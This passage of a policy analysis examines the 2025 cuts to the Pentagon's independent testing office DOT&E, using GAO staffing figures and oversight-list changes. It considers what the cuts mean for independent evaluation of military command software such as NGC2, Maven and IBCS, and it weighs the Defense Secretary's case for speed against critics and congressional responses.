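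The Army's fielding schedule offers a better opportunity. Equipping 15 divisions and corps with NGC2 will take years, so for most of that time some units will have the system and others won't. The Army could have both kinds run the same fire missions against the same opposing force at Fort Irwin, and measure each unit before and after it gets the system. Every division it equips without measuring first leaves one fewer for this comparison. If the equipped units improve much more than those still waiting, the software is the most likely cause. Ideally, the Army would choose at random which of several equally urgent units goes first, since the best-prepared divisions might otherwise get the system earliest and make it look better than it is.

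## Who checks these programs independently now?

Comparing divisions that have NGC2 with divisions still waiting for it would require evaluators independent of the program, and DOD has fewer of them than it had two years ago. On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop work that the law did not require or that duplicated other offices' work, and to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Military Times (2026) reported that he also gave the office seven days to end its contractor support.

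### What DOT&E lost

GAO audited the reorganisation from January to June 2026, using staffing data, documents and interviews. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled when the order came, so at least 76 people stood to lose their jobs. DOT&E sent six rounds of layoff notices before a government-wide pause in November 2025. It also regained some posts, and GAO counted 45 in January 2026.

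| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other posts | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

GAO's figures by office for May 2025 add up to only 89. The other 37 posts presumably belonged mostly to two directorates that disappeared in the reorganisation, one covering "net-centric" (networked), space and missile defence systems and the other covering strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by their names, these were the parts of DOT&E closest to command networks and AI. Some of their work may have moved elsewhere in the office, and the cyber staff are almost back to their old number. But people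 who are good at breaking into a network are not necessarily good at judging whether a battle manager using it picks the right battery.

Before the order, DOT&E had about two programs to oversee for each civilian post. By January 2026 it had nearly four, even though it had shortened its list of programs. Action officers, the staff who follow individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in their expertise. This is a problem for command software because exercises without enemy interference don't test it against jamming.

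The office also lost its civilian deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to a two-star general. Lower-ranking action officers now hold the deputy roles in addition to their own jobs. GAO found that the old deputies had given the office more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programs.

For about two months, staff could not access DOD's central store of raw test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, manages the store under contract, and work on the contract had stopped. DOT&E also has fewer secure rooms for handling classified material. This affects command systems in particular, because the most important findings about them are often secret, as they were for IBCS after 2020.

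GAO concluded that these losses raise the chance of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not confirm any case of a fielded system with a hidden fault. Much of the evidence comes from action officers, who have an interest in a bigger office, though the staffing figures support their account. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a year is a short time for a fault to emerge in the field and the office that would normally document one has shrunk.

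### A shorter oversight list

DOT&E keeps a list of the programs whose operational or live-fire testing it oversees. The list held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in one year.

The fall looks worse than it is, although nobody outside DOD can easily tell by how much. Some programs had finished testing or no longer existed. DOT&E merged others, which shortens the list without ending oversight of any program. It removed a further group because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth how much the staff cuts had contributed to the removals (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

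Some removals from DOT&E's oversight list are easier to justify than others. The Air Force dropped 14 of its largest conventional bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They worked as intended, and DOT&E then took the bomb off the list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. That is a reasonable use of evidence from real operations. The decision on the Army's new rifle, the XM7, is harder to explain. DOT&E stopped overseeing the rifle's operational testing and kept only its live-fire testing under oversight, even though DOT&E's latest annual report had found that the rifle, with its electronic sight, had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

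The rifle example comes from *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* (2025) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for a stronger testing office. POGO counted a drop from 251 to 152 in the programs DOT&E oversees for operational testing, leaving out those it oversees only for live-fire testing.

DOT&E's coverage is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. According to GAO, DOD plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive efforts. Inkstick, an online magazine, quoted GAO's finding that 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technology between 2018 and 2025.

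Action officers worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The services may also choose it simply because it is faster, but the effect on the evidence is the same whatever their motive. The ABMS program, for example, plans to build its later prototypes in the middle tier, and who judges whether they work will depend on whether they are on the list.

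### Which command programs DOT&E still follows

The current oversight list is no longer public. DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), a web page dated 2 July, now sends readers to a link that requires a military access card. The chapters in DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 are the best public guide to what the office was following closely.

| Program | DOT&E's coverage in fiscal 2025 | Other independent scrutiny |
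|---|---|---|
| IBCS | Chapter in the annual report | Army's test command |
| Air Operations Center | Chapter | DoD Inspector General, on the cancelled 10.2 upgrade |
| ABMS | Chapter | GAO, in 2020 and 2023 |
| Joint Fires Network | Two reports to Senate appropriators | GAO, through its audit of CJADC2 as a whole |
| SABRE | No chapter | DoD Inspector General, in 2025 |
| NGC2 | No chapter | Army's test command, and GAO in 2026 |
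| Maven Smart System | No chapter | No dedicated audit publicly known |
| Agent Network | Announced after the report | None publicly known |

DOT&E's report has chapters on the older command programs but none on Maven and NGC2, the newest and fastest-growing ones. Having a chapter doesn't prove that a program is still on the list, though, since the bomb has one too. A program without a chapter may also still be on the list, because the report has about 90 program chapters and the list had 173 entries.

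Maven would seem to qualify easily for DOT&E's list, given its budget and its spread to every combatant command. The criteria include a cost that may exceed the threshold for a major program, strong interest from Congress or DOD, and a contribution to a critical combat mission.

DOT&E's legal power over test plans covers major defense acquisition programs, and DOD does not treat programs on the software pathway as such. A software program therefore comes under DOT&E mainly when the director chooses to list it. Kessel Run's Block 20 was listed but still entered its execution phase without an approved test strategy. Software that belongs to a major weapon, as with IBCS, is more likely to be checked independently because the equipment still needs an initial operational test.

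By custom, the director has also added programs that Congress asked for. According to POGO, Amy Henninger, the nominee for director, declined to commit to continuing this when Warren asked her at a hearing in July 2025.

### The case for the cuts

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. The Pentagon was still defending the cuts as a way to save money in August 2026, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

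Salaries can account for very little of the $300 million saving. Even at $250,000 a year each, 96 civilian posts come to $24 million, so the rest would have to come from contracts and the office's other activities. Warren and Norcross asked who had calculated the figure and complained that DOD had supplied no analysis to justify the order. Some of the saving has probably gone already, since DOT&E has 15 more posts than Hegseth planned and has its data back.

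The complaint about functions outside the statute is partly fair. DOT&E manages several programs that DOD assigned by directive, including one that develops tactics and one that studies how to reduce aircraft losses, and another office could run them. But oversight of most middle-tier and software programs is also discretionary, so an order to concentrate on statutory duties puts pressure on DOT&E to reduce its oversight of new command software.

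DOD's argument about speed is more serious. In November 2025 Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying, the Warfighting Acquisition System, in which portfolio acquisition executives replace program executive officers. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. In other words, DOD should accept a greater chance of wasting money on a disappointing product, because troops are in more danger if they wait years with old equipment. This reasoning can be right. In 2015, officials fielded a faulty update to the Air Operations Center because they thought the old version was worse.

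It is much less clear that DOT&E was causing the wait. In fiscal 2025 it approved 28 test strategies and master plans and 87 individual test plans, and rejected only one in each category. Those figures don't include how long each approval took, and slow approvals can also delay a program. But halving the staff who read the plans seems unlikely to speed up approvals.

The results from the same year also bear on the trade that Hegseth described.

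| DOT&E's finding | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The fall in effectiveness may be due to chance. If the old rate still held, about one year in five would have four or fewer successes out of 11. The long-run figure is more useful: nearly half of the systems that received a verdict over nine years fell short. DOT&E could not reach a full verdict in ten of its 28 system reports for 2025 because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data. More early fielding will lead to more reports without a full verdict.

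Hegseth recommends accepting known faults to get equipment out sooner. But if nobody has measured a fault, officials can't tell whether accepting it has reduced operational risk. His argument for speed therefore supports testing earlier and reporting faster, which DOT&E says it wants to do, but it is a poor reason to have fewer independent testers.

### The critics

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it. Warren and Norcross quoted a former Trump administration official who doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could carry out the tasks the law requires. Warren, Norcross and POGO also recalled the failures that led Congress to create the office, including the M16 rifles that jammed in Vietnam.

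GAO's figures support the critics on capacity, but the critics have offered less evidence of harm. The M16 explains why DOT&E exists, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the office's staff falls to 45, and no critic has yet pointed to a command system that went wrong because DOT&E was not overseeing it. Their most damaging point may be that by May 2026 the office had not reported on the effects of the reorganisation, which Congress had told it to do within 60 days of passing the 2026 appropriations act.

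On 30 July 2026, DOT&E also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO. DOD called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, and an enemy could learn something from many unclassified weaknesses collected in one place. But removing the links does little to keep the reports from a foreign intelligence service, because they had been public for years, they were still reachable on the same website on 17 August, and POGO has posted its own copies. It also makes the reports harder for a taxpayer or a congressional aide to find.

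Withholding these reports from the public may also be unlawful. Federal law requires an unclassified version of the annual report, and POGO cites a second statute that requires DOD to make its reports to Congress public. Warren and Norcross asked DOD to restore the public reports. Without such reports, outsiders would not know how badly IBCS did in 2016.

### What Congress has done

Congress has tried to protect the office without reversing the cuts. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out their statutory duties, and to provide for research contracts like the one that holds the test data. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show DOD is not complying. But the wording they quote sets no minimum budget or number of staff, so DOD can argue about what is enough. It also covers only statutory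 duties, which don't extend to most command software.

The fiscal 2027 bills put more effort into general reform. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a Senate version that would add reporting requirements and limit officials' travel until they meet set objectives. These measures would press DOD to carry out the previous year's acquisition reforms rather than to check whether the products work.

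The House committee's bill comes closer to that. It would set up a program to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DOD, including those that arise in operations, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Such a record could supply the confirmed cases that are missing now. The same bill would create a framework for deploying AI models faster. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of the "lagging pace of acquisitions." Lawmakers want DOD to be both faster and more careful, and have left it to decide which to put first when the two conflict.

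GAO made no formal recommendations about DOT&E, but its letter to the committees listed matters for them to consider. The committees could require DOT&E to cover middle-tier and other programs outside the major class. They could also review the director's authority over staffing and senior posts, or have DOD build its own store of test data and provide more secure rooms. Wider coverage would help command software most, if it came with more staff. Without more staff, adding the roughly 95 uncovered middle-tier efforts to the current list would leave about six programs for each civilian post.

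### The services' own reforms

If DOT&E covers less, more depends on how well the services judge their own programs. In its audit of 3 December 2026, GAO compared the services' plans for setting requirements and managing portfolios (groups of related programs) with the practices of leading companies. The plans included some of those practices, such as having users and other interested offices advise the portfolio managers. They fell short on iterative development and on letting those managers make trade-offs, such as giving up one feature to deliver another sooner.

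GAO attributed this partly to the services' reluctance to hand over the power and partly to the difficulty of combining requirements, budgets and acquisition, which DOD has long run as separate processes. A lack of authority has hurt command programs before. The chief architect of ABMS could not order changes to projects that other officers ran, and a portfolio executive who cannot move money or drop a requirement would be in much the same position.

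Executives with more power to shift money between programs would still need someone to check them, because they have a stake in making their choices look good. Meanwhile, DOD is moving its department-level reviews from individual systems to broader questions. Both changes are defensible, but together they leave fewer people outside a program whose job is to check whether its product works. The services still have their own test commands, but these report to the same chief of staff who wants the equipment.

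### What GAO can do instead

GAO can audit a program whether or not it is on DOT&E's list. It audited NGC2 because the Senate asked, and its staff can read classified documents. It can determine whether a program has a cost estimate, a schedule and a test strategy, and whether managers acted on the testers' findings. It can also compare programs across services and review them again years later, as it did with ABMS.

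GAO runs no tests because its auditors have no crews, ranges or jammers. For NGC2, they relied on reports from the Army's own evaluators. GAO can bring good test reports to the attention of the committees that control the money, but if those reports don't exist, it can only point out that they are missing. A weaker DOT&E therefore also leaves GAO with less evidence to use.

GAO audits are also slow compared with software development. A team with weekly releases would have issued about 75 versions during the audit of the Army's networks. And DOD can ignore GAO's recommendations. Eight months after GAO made its 13 recommendations on test policy, Warren and Norcross wrote that DOD and the services had not addressed any of them.

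A GAO audit of Maven could establish whether anyone in DOD has measured how often its flags are wrong, under what conditions and with which crews. If nobody has, GAO could recommend that DOD find out, but someone other than GAO would have to run the trials.
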